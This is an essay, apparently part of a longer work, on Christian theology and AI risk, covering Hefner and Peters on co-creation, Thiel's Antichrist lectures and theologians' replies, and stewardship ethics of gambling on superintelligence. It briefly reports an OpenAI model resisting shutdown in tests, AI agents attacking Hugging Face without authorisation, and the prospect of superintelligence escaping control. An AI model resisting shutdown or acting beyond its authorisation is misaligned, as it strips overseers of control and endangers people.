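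Speakers at the Missional AI Summit in London in July 2026 wanted Christians to help shape AI before people with "very different values" defined it, according to Laryea in *AI Is an evangelistic opportunity but Christians must shape its future*. AI companies defend their own race in much the same way, saying that someone worse would otherwise win. The argument is more modest for churches, since they mostly adapt models others have trained. A church can teach a chatbot good doctrine without learning whether the underlying model has developed a dangerous aim.

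### The created co-creator

Philip Hefner gives invention a higher place than any of these practical arguments do by calling humans "created co-creators." He coined the phrase in the early 1980s for an essay on creation and developed it most fully in *The Human Factor* (1993). Humans are "created" because they owe their existence and abilities to God, who alone can make something from nothing. They are "co-creators" because God is still creating, and they join in that work when they turn existing things into new ones. On this view, making things is part of bearing God's image, and humans may add to creation rather than only look after it as stewards.

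Other Christians have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. *Prometheus and Christ*, by a blogger writing as hommepresse, sets out the ideas of the German engineer and philosopher Friedrich Dessauer, who called technology the greatest event in history after Christ's death and resurrection. Dessauer thought God had given technology to humans so that they could answer the calling of Genesis, though he granted that it brought new moral problems. Primeau (2026) argues in *Logos-Like Machines*, published in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, that a creature made in the Creator's image will naturally be creative, so Christians should expect AI and welcome it, "in theory, at least". He worries about pride, however. He points out that Genesis traces metalworking to a descendant of Cain, and he thinks many developers are captivated by transhumanism, the hope of surpassing human nature through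 technology.

At a conference in Amsterdam, the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston denounced Hefner's idea as a threat to the environment. Hefner thought many of his critics were mistaken but admitted that his first versions had been too simple. Rolston had reason to worry, because people who believe they are continuing God's work may find it hard to accept that they should stop. The word "created" is a reminder that they are not God, but it does not help them judge which projects are too dangerous.

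Hefner applied the idea to AI in a 2022 essay and in an interview with the theologian Ted Peters for Patheos' *Creating an AI Co-Creator?* (2023). He proposed that the more perfectly robots serve human needs, the more they will function like humans, until humans, themselves co-creators, have created a co-creator of their own. In his view, humans will likewise function more like God as they serve God's purposes more perfectly, but the servant does not become the master in either case. He compared the robot to a dog that does a human's job by fetching a beer from the fridge but is still a dog.

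His parallel is more alarming than he seems to have intended. It assumes that creatures serve their maker, but in Genesis the humans God made in his image disobey him almost at once. If humans are to their machines as God is to humans, they should be prepared for their machines to disobey them. God could send Adam and Eve out of the garden and post a guard at the gate, but nobody knows whether a company could exert that kind of control over a system more capable than its staff.

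Hefner saw that a good invention could go wrong without a wicked user. He borrowed the theologian Paul Tillich's word "demonic" for a good that turns against itself, and thought it "banal" to say only that people could use robots for good or evil, which is all Bird's spade shows. An AI developed with no evil purpose, in Hefner's view, might still end up killing. He held that a general who orders the killing shares the blame, but left open whether the robot's creator does too. The evangelicals who signed the 2019 statement had an answer, since they believed God would judge humans for what their tools do.

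### Ted Peters on tools and superintelligence

Peters, an emeritus professor at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, uses Hefner's idea mainly to restrain people's hopes. He argues that even if humans made machines more creative than themselves, they would only have rearranged what already exists, so neither they nor the machines would be gods. He adds that no invention can cure original sin. This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to save the world, but it does not reduce the danger from AI, because a machine could kill people without being a god.

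In Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025), Peters also warns that superintelligence might make humanity extinct and that bad actors might use AI to dominate the world. He co-signed the ministers' letter to Trump, which he thought "fairly well-worded", and highlights its distinction between powerful tools and machines that nobody knows how to control. He wants to keep AI as a means to human flourishing and to "stop development before a monster gets loose", and he welcomed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. As evidence, he cites a report that OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in tests by the non-profit Palisade Research, and he wonders whether a self is emerging. The tests are relevant, but a system trained to complete tasks may learn to avoid interruptions without having a self to protect.

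In *Artificial Intelligence versus Agape Love*, Peters calls the transhumanist vision of a posthuman superintelligence unrealistic and compares it to a false messiah. Prohibiting such a machine could still make sense, because he chiefly rejects the hope that it would bring people closer to perfection, and a machine that failed to do that could still kill people. He also says people should be grateful for whatever good AI research does along the way.

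His position shows that a Christian can value invention as a share in God's creativity and still want one kind of machine prohibited. He also sets the clearest limit of any writer here who favours building AI, because he asks both what people want it for and whether they can control it.

### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, makes the most elaborate religious argument against restraining AI. It is about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect to rule the world before Christ returns. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, lists lecture series in San Francisco, Paris, Rome and Nashville between autumn 2025 and October 2026. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, recalls that guards in Nashville took away notebooks and Bibles, so reporters have relied mainly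 on leaked recordings. But Thiel had already explained his reasoning publicly in an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*.

Thiel begins with two novels of the early twentieth century, one by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the other by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic man comes to rule the world, but neither author explains convincingly why people let him. Thiel thinks later history provides an explanation. Since 1945 people have known that weapons could destroy everything, and people who are frightened enough might submit to any government that promised to prevent it. The Antichrist would therefore come to power "by talking about Armageddon all the time". His slogan would be "peace and safety", which Paul describes people saying just before sudden destruction (1 Thessalonians 5:3).

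Thiel sees the beginnings of this in Nick Bostrom's argument that preventing disaster from new technologies requires effective global governance. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, Thiel says, such a government would have to monitor every keystroke everywhere. It would also have no rivals, and people who hated it would have nowhere to go.

He does not deny that AI is dangerous. He says people should worry about both Armageddon and the Antichrist, but "way more" about the Antichrist, because nobody else does. He also thinks that stopping new technology is more dangerous than building it, because people in a society without growth fight over what there is and drift towards tyranny. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs his conclusion as a willingness to accept somewhat more risk from technology in exchange for growth, a position many economists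 could share.

Thiel has been less measured in his lectures. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him in San Francisco describing this century's Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Bostrom, the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that these legionnaires are supposed to be unwitting, campaigning for treaties and regulations that a tyrant would later find useful. Tuddenham reports that in Nashville Thiel accused Pope Leo of taking up AI to distract people from the church's child abuse scandals.

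Thiel relies on prophecy much more than on the dominion mandate. He came closest to the mandate in *Against Edenism*, a 2015 essay in First Things, where he praised a "Judeo-Western optimism" that believes "the forces of chaos and nature can and will be mastered". He traced this movement from chaos to order back to the opening of Genesis. None of the other writers comes as close to a religion of unchecked mastery. However, the verse he quotes describes God's spirit moving over the dark water before any humans exist.

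Thiel's fear of a world tyranny is reasonable, and Bostrom shares it and counts a permanent one as an existential risk. They disagree about whether tyranny or extinction is more likely, and whether guarding against one would bring on the other. Thiel puts tyranny first mainly because people neglect it, which is a reason to think about the danger more but doesn't make it any larger.

Thiel also moves too quickly from regulation to world government. In 1987, governments agreed to protect the ozone layer without merging into one state. A treaty on the largest data centres would need inspectors, but it would not need to record what everyone types. He concedes that the AI might "still" go mad under a world state, which is a good objection to relying on one but does not make AI any less dangerous.

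### Theologians' replies to Thiel

Some of the replies concern the *katechon*, the "restrainer" who in 2 Thessalonians 2 holds back the lawless one until the appointed time. Christians have often identified the restrainer with the Roman Empire or another force of order. The Catholic Herald (2026) points out that Thiel departs from tradition by identifying the restrainer with technological progress, which he sees as holding back a tyrannical world state.

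Decades ago, the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to the work of Carl Schmitt, the jurist who revived the idea of the *katechon*, or restrainer, and joined the Nazis. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, Palaver (2025) replies that the restrainer is not holy. It "contains" violence in both senses, because it limits violence and uses it. He warns that Christians who forget this end up blessing empires, as Russian church leaders did when they called Russia a *katechon* in its war on Ukraine. He would rather see nations give up some sovereignty and live as equals, which he says need not produce a world state. Palaver credits Thiel with seeing that a restrainer can turn into the Antichrist. He also shows that Thiel has used the language of stewardship, quoting a 2007 essay in which Thiel asked what a Christian leader should do to be "a wise steward for our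 time".

In *Peter Thiel in Rome*, the Italian Jesuit Antonio Spadaro (2026) grants that technology could become an instrument of total control and that talk of peace can hide injustice. But he argues that Thiel's remedy of faster AI, less regulation and more rivalry between powers would make the outcome Thiel fears more likely. Palantir builds surveillance systems that a totalitarian government could use, and rivalry makes it harder to deal with the global risks that Thiel himself acknowledges. Both Spadaro and Lichtenberg remark that the theory suits Thiel's investments. That is a reason to check the theory carefully, but Spadaro's argument about consequences doesn't depend on what Thiel owns.

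The theologian Douglas Farrow argues in *Corrupting the Katechon* (2026) that the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon is unbiblical, because "Armageddon is Antichrist’s doing and Antichrist’s fate". Nobody can then steer between them, which is a serious problem for Thiel, who hopes to find a third way. Farrow allows that technology may help or hinder the Antichrist, but denies that it can summon or restrain him. If so, Christians have to judge a law on AI by whether it is wise, and cannot dismiss it as the Antichrist's work. Farrow agrees with Thiel that fear of innovation is no solution and that people need prudence, but he doubts that technology billionaires have it and thinks Thiel lacks Francis Bacon's sense of human fallenness.

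The ending of Solovyov's story also counts against Thiel's theory, as Lichtenberg observes. The Antichrist offers each branch of Christianity what it has always wanted, and most Christians accept. An old monk then asks him what he believes about Christ, and he cannot answer. The few who refused his gifts are martyred and rise again, and his empire falls. Christians defeat him by refusing a bargain, without any help from technology.

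Paolo Benanti, the Vatican adviser who signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, compared Thiel's project to "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026). Some conservative Protestants are just as hostile. A writer in The Washington Stand, the Family Research Council's news site, likened Thiel's philosophy to that of Sauron and Saruman, the villains of *The Lord of the Rings*. The council's president, Tony Perkins, had once warned Christians about environmentalism, so people can distrust climate campaigners without sharing Thiel's view of AI.

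### Ruling a tool that may resist

None of these writers rejects limits outright. Thiel comes closest, because he treats regulating AI as helping the Antichrist, but even he calls new technologies dangerous. Willour, Martin and Primeau worry about bad uses and bad motives. Only Peters and, in half a sentence, Bird set a limit on what AI itself may become.

Peters, Bird and Martin do not all mean the same thing by treating AI as a tool. Peters means it as a rule that people should keep AI as a tool and not build anything that would stop being one. Bird means it as a description, and Martin's comparison with microphones implies the same. If AI simply is a tool, the only thing that can go wrong is how people use it. That is true enough of AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, but not of the AI agents that attacked the Hugging Face platform without authorisation in July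 2026. The owner of such a system must decide what to use it for, as with any tool, but must also find out whether it will do as he asks.

The dominion mandate suits this problem better than the comparison with spades. In Genesis 1:28 God tells humans to rule animals, which have aims of their own, and the Hebrew for "subdue" implies resistance. A herdsman manages his cattle with fences and training, and by not keeping more than he can handle. Someone who thinks of AI this way will want to know how strong the existing controls are before building a more powerful system. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, appealed to the same text in December 2026. The Christian Post's *Gov. Wes Moore frames AI fears in 'biblical terms'* (2026) reports his view that people dislike AI because it means losing control, when God gave dominion to humanity and not to robots.

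The Bible also describes a creature that humans cannot rule. In Job 41 God asks Job whether the sea monster Leviathan would agree to be his slave for life, or whether he could put it on a leash for his girls to play with. Job could not, and nobody blames him because he did not make Leviathan, but a company that built a machine it could not control would not have that excuse.

The optimists could accept this and keep most of what they value. Predicting protein shapes, translating the Bible and tracking rare birds do not require a machine that might escape control. The harder case would be a cure that only a superintelligence could find.

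## How much risk may a steward take?

A Christian who hopes that superintelligence will cure disease may think the cure is worth some danger. The fifth step of the stewardship argument is that a duty not to breach a trust includes a duty to reduce any serious risk of breaching it. A believer who accepts this still has to decide how large a risk is serious and which benefits could justify one. The watchman who leaves a vault open gains nothing by his carelessness, but an AI company that takes a risk may greatly benefit other people.

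### A venture with a one-in-ten chance of ruin

Suppose a steward can stake his master's whole estate on a venture that has a 90% chance of doubling it and a 10% chance of losing it for good. The expected value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0, or 1.8 times the estate, so a steward who maximizes expected value will accept. As long as the venture keeps succeeding and he can repeat it on the same terms, he has the same reason to accept again.

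| Ventures | Chance that anything survives | Size of the estate if it survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 5 | 59% | 32 times | 19 times |
| 10 | 35% | 1,024 times | 357 times |
| 20 | 12% | about 1 million times | about 127,000 times |

The expected value keeps rising because success, though less and less likely, would make the estate enormous. But the master will probably come home to find nothing left.

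A trustee may not gamble what belongs to someone else. Most people would say the steward had no right to accept even the first venture, even though it is a good bet, because the loss would fall on a master who never agreed to it. On DeWeese's account, the steward runs the estate as the owner would, so how much risk he may take depends on the owner's attitude to risk. A master with a thousand such estates might want every steward to try the venture once, since he would probably finish with about 1,800 estates' worth and could bear the losses, while a master with only one estate would have a one-in-ten chance of ruin.

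Believers disagree about which kind of owner God is. In the midrash on Ecclesiastes, nobody comes after humans to repair the world, while Llewellyn and Khalid think God could replace humanity. But a steward who is unsure how his master would take a total loss has good reason not to risk one, because he can't recover a lost estate but can usually accept a venture later if he learns that his master approves.

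He could also stake only part of the estate. If he staked half of what he had each time, the expected value after five ventures would be 5.4 times the original estate. Even if all five failed, a 1-in-100,000 chance, he would still have a thirty-second of it. Much of what Christians hope to get from AI carries a similarly limited risk. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, can fail without ruining the world. But anyone who stakes humanity's survival on a superintelligence has to stake all of it.

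One safety researcher put the odds of extinction by AI within ten years at "greater than one in ten", so the 10% in the example is not fanciful. But the example is simpler than the real choice, because the steward knows the odds and keeps the estate if he refuses. Without superintelligence, humanity would still face pandemics and nuclear war, and people would keep dying of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. If refusing carried the same 10% chance of ruin, even the most cautious trustee should accept the venture. Anyone who defends the gamble on these grounds must therefore show that the danger of waiting is comparable, and that a slower and safer route would not bring most of the same benefits.

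### The servant who buried the money

The parable of the talents, in Matthew 25:14–30, seems to condemn the cautious trustee. A man leaving on a journey entrusts five talents to one servant, two to another and one to a third, according to their ability. A talent was about twenty years' wages for a labourer. The first two servants trade with the money and double it. The third is afraid, buries his talent and returns it intact. The master calls him wicked and lazy, has him thrown out into the darkness and gives his talent to the servant who now has ten.

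Many interpreters read the parable of the talents as a lesson in boldness. *The Parable of the Talents*, from Enter the Bible, contrasts "responsible and imaginative action with the master's resources" with a fearful life of hoarding. Bible Gateway's *Theology of Work Bible Commentary*, discussing the similar parable of the ten minas in Luke 19, says the only thing Jesus condemns is playing it safe. The commentary concedes that Luke does not say what would have happened if the other servants had lost money, but it still infers that every investment made in faithful service pleases God, whether or not it pays off. That may be comforting to someone whose business or mission has failed, but it is much harder to believe of a venture that might kill the rest of the household.

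An early variant of the story does include a servant who loses the money. Eusebius, a fourth-century church historian, knew a gospel in Hebrew script, now lost, in which one servant multiplies his master's money, one hides it, and one spends it on prostitutes and flute girls. The master sends the spendthrift to prison but only rebukes the servant who hid the money. Eusebius wondered whether Matthew's harsh ending, too, was meant for a wasteful servant. In this variant, losing the money is worse than burying it, but the spendthrift lost it through vice, so the story doesn't show how the master would treat an honest trader whose ship sank.

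Other interpreters defend the servant who buried his talent. Psephizo's *Is God a ruthless exploiter of our talents in Matthew 25?* quotes the biblical scholar Richard Rohrbaugh, who says that people in the ancient Mediterranean thought the amount of wealth was fixed, so anyone who gained more had taken it from somebody else. On this view, Jesus's hearers would have sided with the third servant. He also has some support in the Talmud, where the rabbi Samuel says that burying money is the only proper way to guard it for another person. Working Preacher's *Twenty-fifth Sunday after Pentecost* adds that the master is a poor stand-in for Jesus, because he harvests what he did not sow and wants interest, which Exodus and Leviticus forbid.

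The master is still more likely to represent Christ, as traditionally thought, because Matthew puts the parable among others about being ready for Christ's return. But the story supports risk-taking less than the lesson in boldness suggests. The master tells the frightened servant that he should have put the money with the bankers to earn interest. That was the safest investment available, and the master would apparently have accepted it. He had also divided his money among three servants, so none of them could lose it all. In the parable just before this one, five bridesmaids miss a wedding because they did not bring enough oil for their lamps. Read as a whole, the chapter suggests that a steward must put the master's goods to use and also prepare for what could go wrong.

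### Catholic guidance on precaution

The Vatican (2006) discusses precaution directly in paragraph 469 of the *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church*, an official handbook. The paragraph is for authorities who must decide about health or environmental risks when the data are scarce or contradictory, and it describes precaution as a set of guidelines for managing uncertainty, not a rule. It says authorities should compare the risks and benefits of every option, "including the decision not to intervene". Their decisions should be temporary, open to change as new facts emerge, and proportionate to the measures they already take against other risks. The handbook adds that the process must be transparent because science cannot quickly establish that a risk is absent.

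Both sides of the climate dispute can use paragraph 469. Catholic Online's *Catholic Social Doctrine* introduces it with a warning about hidden agendas and the remark that "Histrionics sometimes hides scientific facts." This resembles the Cornwall Alliance's suspicion of speculative and global harms, although the paragraph is about such uncertain cases.

In paragraph 184 of *Laudato Si'*, Francis repeats the handbook's call to compare risks and benefits, but two paragraphs later he goes well beyond it. He starts from the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Francis also reverses the burden of proof, so those who want to go ahead with a project must demonstrate that it will not cause serious harm. He thinks this protects people who are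 too weak to defend their interests or gather conclusive evidence, and future generations fit that description better than anyone.

The two paragraphs can lead to different answers. A steward who only weighed risks against benefits might accept the estate venture because its expected value is so high, while one who followed paragraph 186 would have to refuse until someone showed it was safe. The handbook's preference for temporary decisions also supports refusal, because governments can lift a ban on superintelligence when they learn more but cannot reverse an extinction. A ban is not fully reversible either, though, since lifting it would not bring back patients who died while it was in force.

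The *Compendium* also limits what people may do as a precaution. Its chapter on peace says that a preventive war "without clear proof that an attack is imminent" raises serious moral and legal questions. A government could therefore stop a dangerous AI project on its own territory without proof of catastrophe, but it would need far more evidence to bomb a rival's data centre.

### How probable a danger must be before it binds

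In the USCCB's *Global Climate Change* (2001), the American Catholic bishops wrote that when the consequences of not acting are serious, significant scientific consensus "justifies, indeed can obligate" action to avert danger, even without full certainty. They based this on prudence, which they defined as intelligence applied to action, and they denied that it simply means playing safe. Millennial's *Prudence and Climate Change* (2014) used their statement to answer people who want absolute certainty about the causes and consequences of warming before acting.

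The bishops' test is harder to apply to AI because experts disagree widely about the danger. The bishops looked for consensus that a danger exists, while the religious leaders who signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence wanted consensus that it would be safe. So when experts disagree, the bishops' test does not yet oblige anyone to act, but the signers' test forbids developing superintelligence. Francis is closer to the signers because he reverses the burden of proof.

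Catholic moralists have argued since the sixteenth century about the related question of what a person may do when it is uncertain whether a law forbids an action. Catholic Answers' *Probabilism* (2019) sets out the rival positions. The strictest moralists, the tutiorists, permitted an action only if it was almost certainly lawful. The laxists permitted it if there was even a slight probability that it was lawful. Popes condemned laxism in 1679 and strict tutiorism in 1690. Between these extremes, the Dominican Bartholomew Medina taught probabilism, which permits an action if there is a solid case that it is lawful, even when the case against it is stronger. His critics required the case for lawfulness to be stronger than the case against, or at least about equal to it.

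Most probabilists thought that five or six learned and prudent theologians could make an opinion solid enough to act on, but probabilists did not allow this reasoning when a person had to secure an obligatory end or when someone else had an established right. A steward is in both positions, because he must preserve the estate and it belongs to his master. A company that wants to build superintelligence could easily find five or six serious scientists who think the danger is small, but if it is a steward, probabilism would not let it rely on them. Human Life International's *Can Catholics Apply the Principle of Probabilism to Abortion Decisions?* quotes the American bishops' doctrine committee, which also rules out probabilism "where the risk of taking life is present". In the textbook example, a hunter who sees something move in the bushes may not shoot if it might be a man, even if it is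 more probably a deer.

Taken literally, the committee's phrase would forbid everyone to drive, so it cannot settle how much risk is too much. Some moralists had a more flexible rule for debts, under which someone unsure whether he has paid must pay in proportion to his doubt. This rule resembles expected value and is a fair way to divide money, but extinction cannot be divided because it either happens or does not.

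In *Six Approaches to Making Ethical Decisions in Cases of Uncertainty and Risk*, the ethicist Brian Patrick Green describes the gambler's principle, a rule for losses of that size. Hans Jonas stated it as a ban on staking everything "in the affairs of humanity", and the philosopher Michael Davis stated it as "don't bet more than you can afford to lose". Davis reasoned that if no plausible benefit would make people willing to suffer a harm, they should not run any risk of it, however small. A steward who follows this rule will refuse the estate venture without calculating anything.

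Davis's version is too strict, though. Almost any powerful technology has a tiny chance of ending in catastrophe, but so does going without it. A laboratory that might leak a virus might also produce the vaccine for the next one. A steward therefore needs some level below which he may ignore a risk. The builders of the atomic bomb had to find one, because some of them worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Green notes that they continued because they feared Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Arthur Compton, a physicist who was one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the calculated chance had exceeded about three in a million. Others on the project said the danger had never been real.

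A chance of one in ten is more than thirty thousand times Compton's limit. Physicists could calculate the danger to the atmosphere from known laws, but estimates of the danger from AI rely on judgement, so a believer can reasonably reject the high ones. But someone who accepts anything close to them can conclude that companies have passed the limit, even without knowing exactly where it lies.

### Critics of stewardship as an ideal

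Some Christians who want to protect the earth think stewardship is the wrong way to describe the task. The philosopher Clare Palmer argued in a 1992 essay that the image makes God an absentee landlord who has left humans in charge of his possessions. She also argued that it treats nature as a stock of resources and sets humans apart from it. The biblical scholar Richard Bauckham, in *The Bible and Ecology* (2010), objects that the idea of stewardship wrongly suggests people know enough to manage the planet, and leaves out what God does there. He would rather start from passages such as Psalm 104, in which lions get their food from God and humans are one creature among many.

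These criticisms have spread among evangelicals. Bob on Books' review *Beyond Stewardship* describes a newer generation of Christian environmentalists who doubt that "stewardship" is the best word. Some essays in the book it reviews, which David Warners and Matthew Heun edited for Calvin University's press in 2019, expand the idea of stewardship, and others abandon it. In Calvin Chimes' *Calvin professors publish new book rethinking Christian environmental stewardship*, Heun says that people who see themselves as kin to other creatures think about honouring and serving them, and would not say, "I'm going to steward a resource now." Christian Scholar's Review's *Stewardship as an Environmental and Economic Ethic* asks whether Christians should then give up the metaphor in economics and business too.

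DeWeese partly answers this. He describes humans as guests on another's property, who stand on the same side of the gulf between creature and creator as "the humblest earthworm". A steward who remembers this has little to be vain about. DeWeese also points out that denying humans any special position takes moral judgement, which only humans have. Whatever they call themselves, humans can wreck the earth, unlike earthworms. But the image of God as an absent landlord is harder to remove from the idea of stewardship, because the master in the Gospel parables is away.

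If the critics are right, humans may not hold the world in trust at all, which casts doubt on the second step of the stewardship argument. Humans would still have reasons not to destroy the world. Kinship gives people a direct duty to other creatures, a duty DeWeese denies, and love of neighbour forbids killing everyone. Kinship is weaker support for the survival of humans in particular, since other creatures might do better without them.

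Bauckham's charge of vanity counts more heavily against gambling on superintelligence than against the duty to prevent extinction. People who don't know enough to manage the planet don't know enough to stake it on a machine they don't understand, and not building the machine takes no great skill. The charge is more damaging to anyone who would build a superintelligence to manage the world better. Bauckham's emphasis on God's activity could encourage risk-taking, though, if it led believers to expect a rescue. But a God who is active in the world, and may avert a disaster, will also see who caused it.

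### Who bears the duty

The American bishops wrote that the duty to avert climate dangers "weighs more heavily upon those with the power to act". Francis similarly expects those with greater power to take more responsibility for the common good, and observes that some parts of the economy now have more power than states. By this standard, the companies that build the most powerful AI have the heaviest duty, since they create the danger and know most about it. The Vatican handbook says of biotechnology that scientists work with material that belongs to "the patrimony of humanity" and is meant for future generations as well, and that company directors must consider the common good as well as legitimate profit. Both points could apply to AI companies, since they train their models on what humanity has written.

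AI companies reply that if they stopped, someone less careful would go ahead. Suppose ten stewards share the estate and any of them can stake all of it. One who expects the others to gamble anyway might join in to improve the odds, and if he could improve them, his master might be better off. But all ten can reason this way, each confident that he is the careful one. Under trust law, a trustee who learns that a fellow trustee is about to gamble away the fund must instead try to prevent it, by going to court if necessary. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent is to ask governments for rules that bind both it and its competitors.

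Only governments can stop every company at once, and they have to do it in advance. Green considers the polluter-pays principle obsolete where damage may be planetary and irreversible, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue or to pay. Francis says that states can no longer ignore their responsibility for oversight and enforcement, including "where potential or uncertain risks are involved". But he thinks politicians will always hesitate unless the public presses them, because precautions cost money now and may show no results within one government's term.

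Churches and ordinary believers can supply some of that pressure. McLellan reports in The Irish Catholic that at a Vatican forum Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, asked the Catholic Church to call for a pause on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence until someone works out how to control them. Tegmark wanted "clear moral leadership", which a church can offer without technical expertise. Francis says the church does not presume to settle scientific questions, so a bishop who followed him could insist that companies prove their systems safe but should let scientists judge the proof. A parishioner with no connection to AI can do little more than vote, write to a representative and support people working on the problem. If she does those things and the companies go ahead, she has not breached the trust.

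Luke 12 supports grading the duty in this way. After the story of the drunken steward, Jesus says that a servant who knew what his master wanted and did not prepare will receive many blows, and one who did not know will receive few. He adds that much will be required of anyone who has been given much. The heads of the leading AI companies have been given much, and several of them acknowledged the danger by signing the 2023 statement on extinction.
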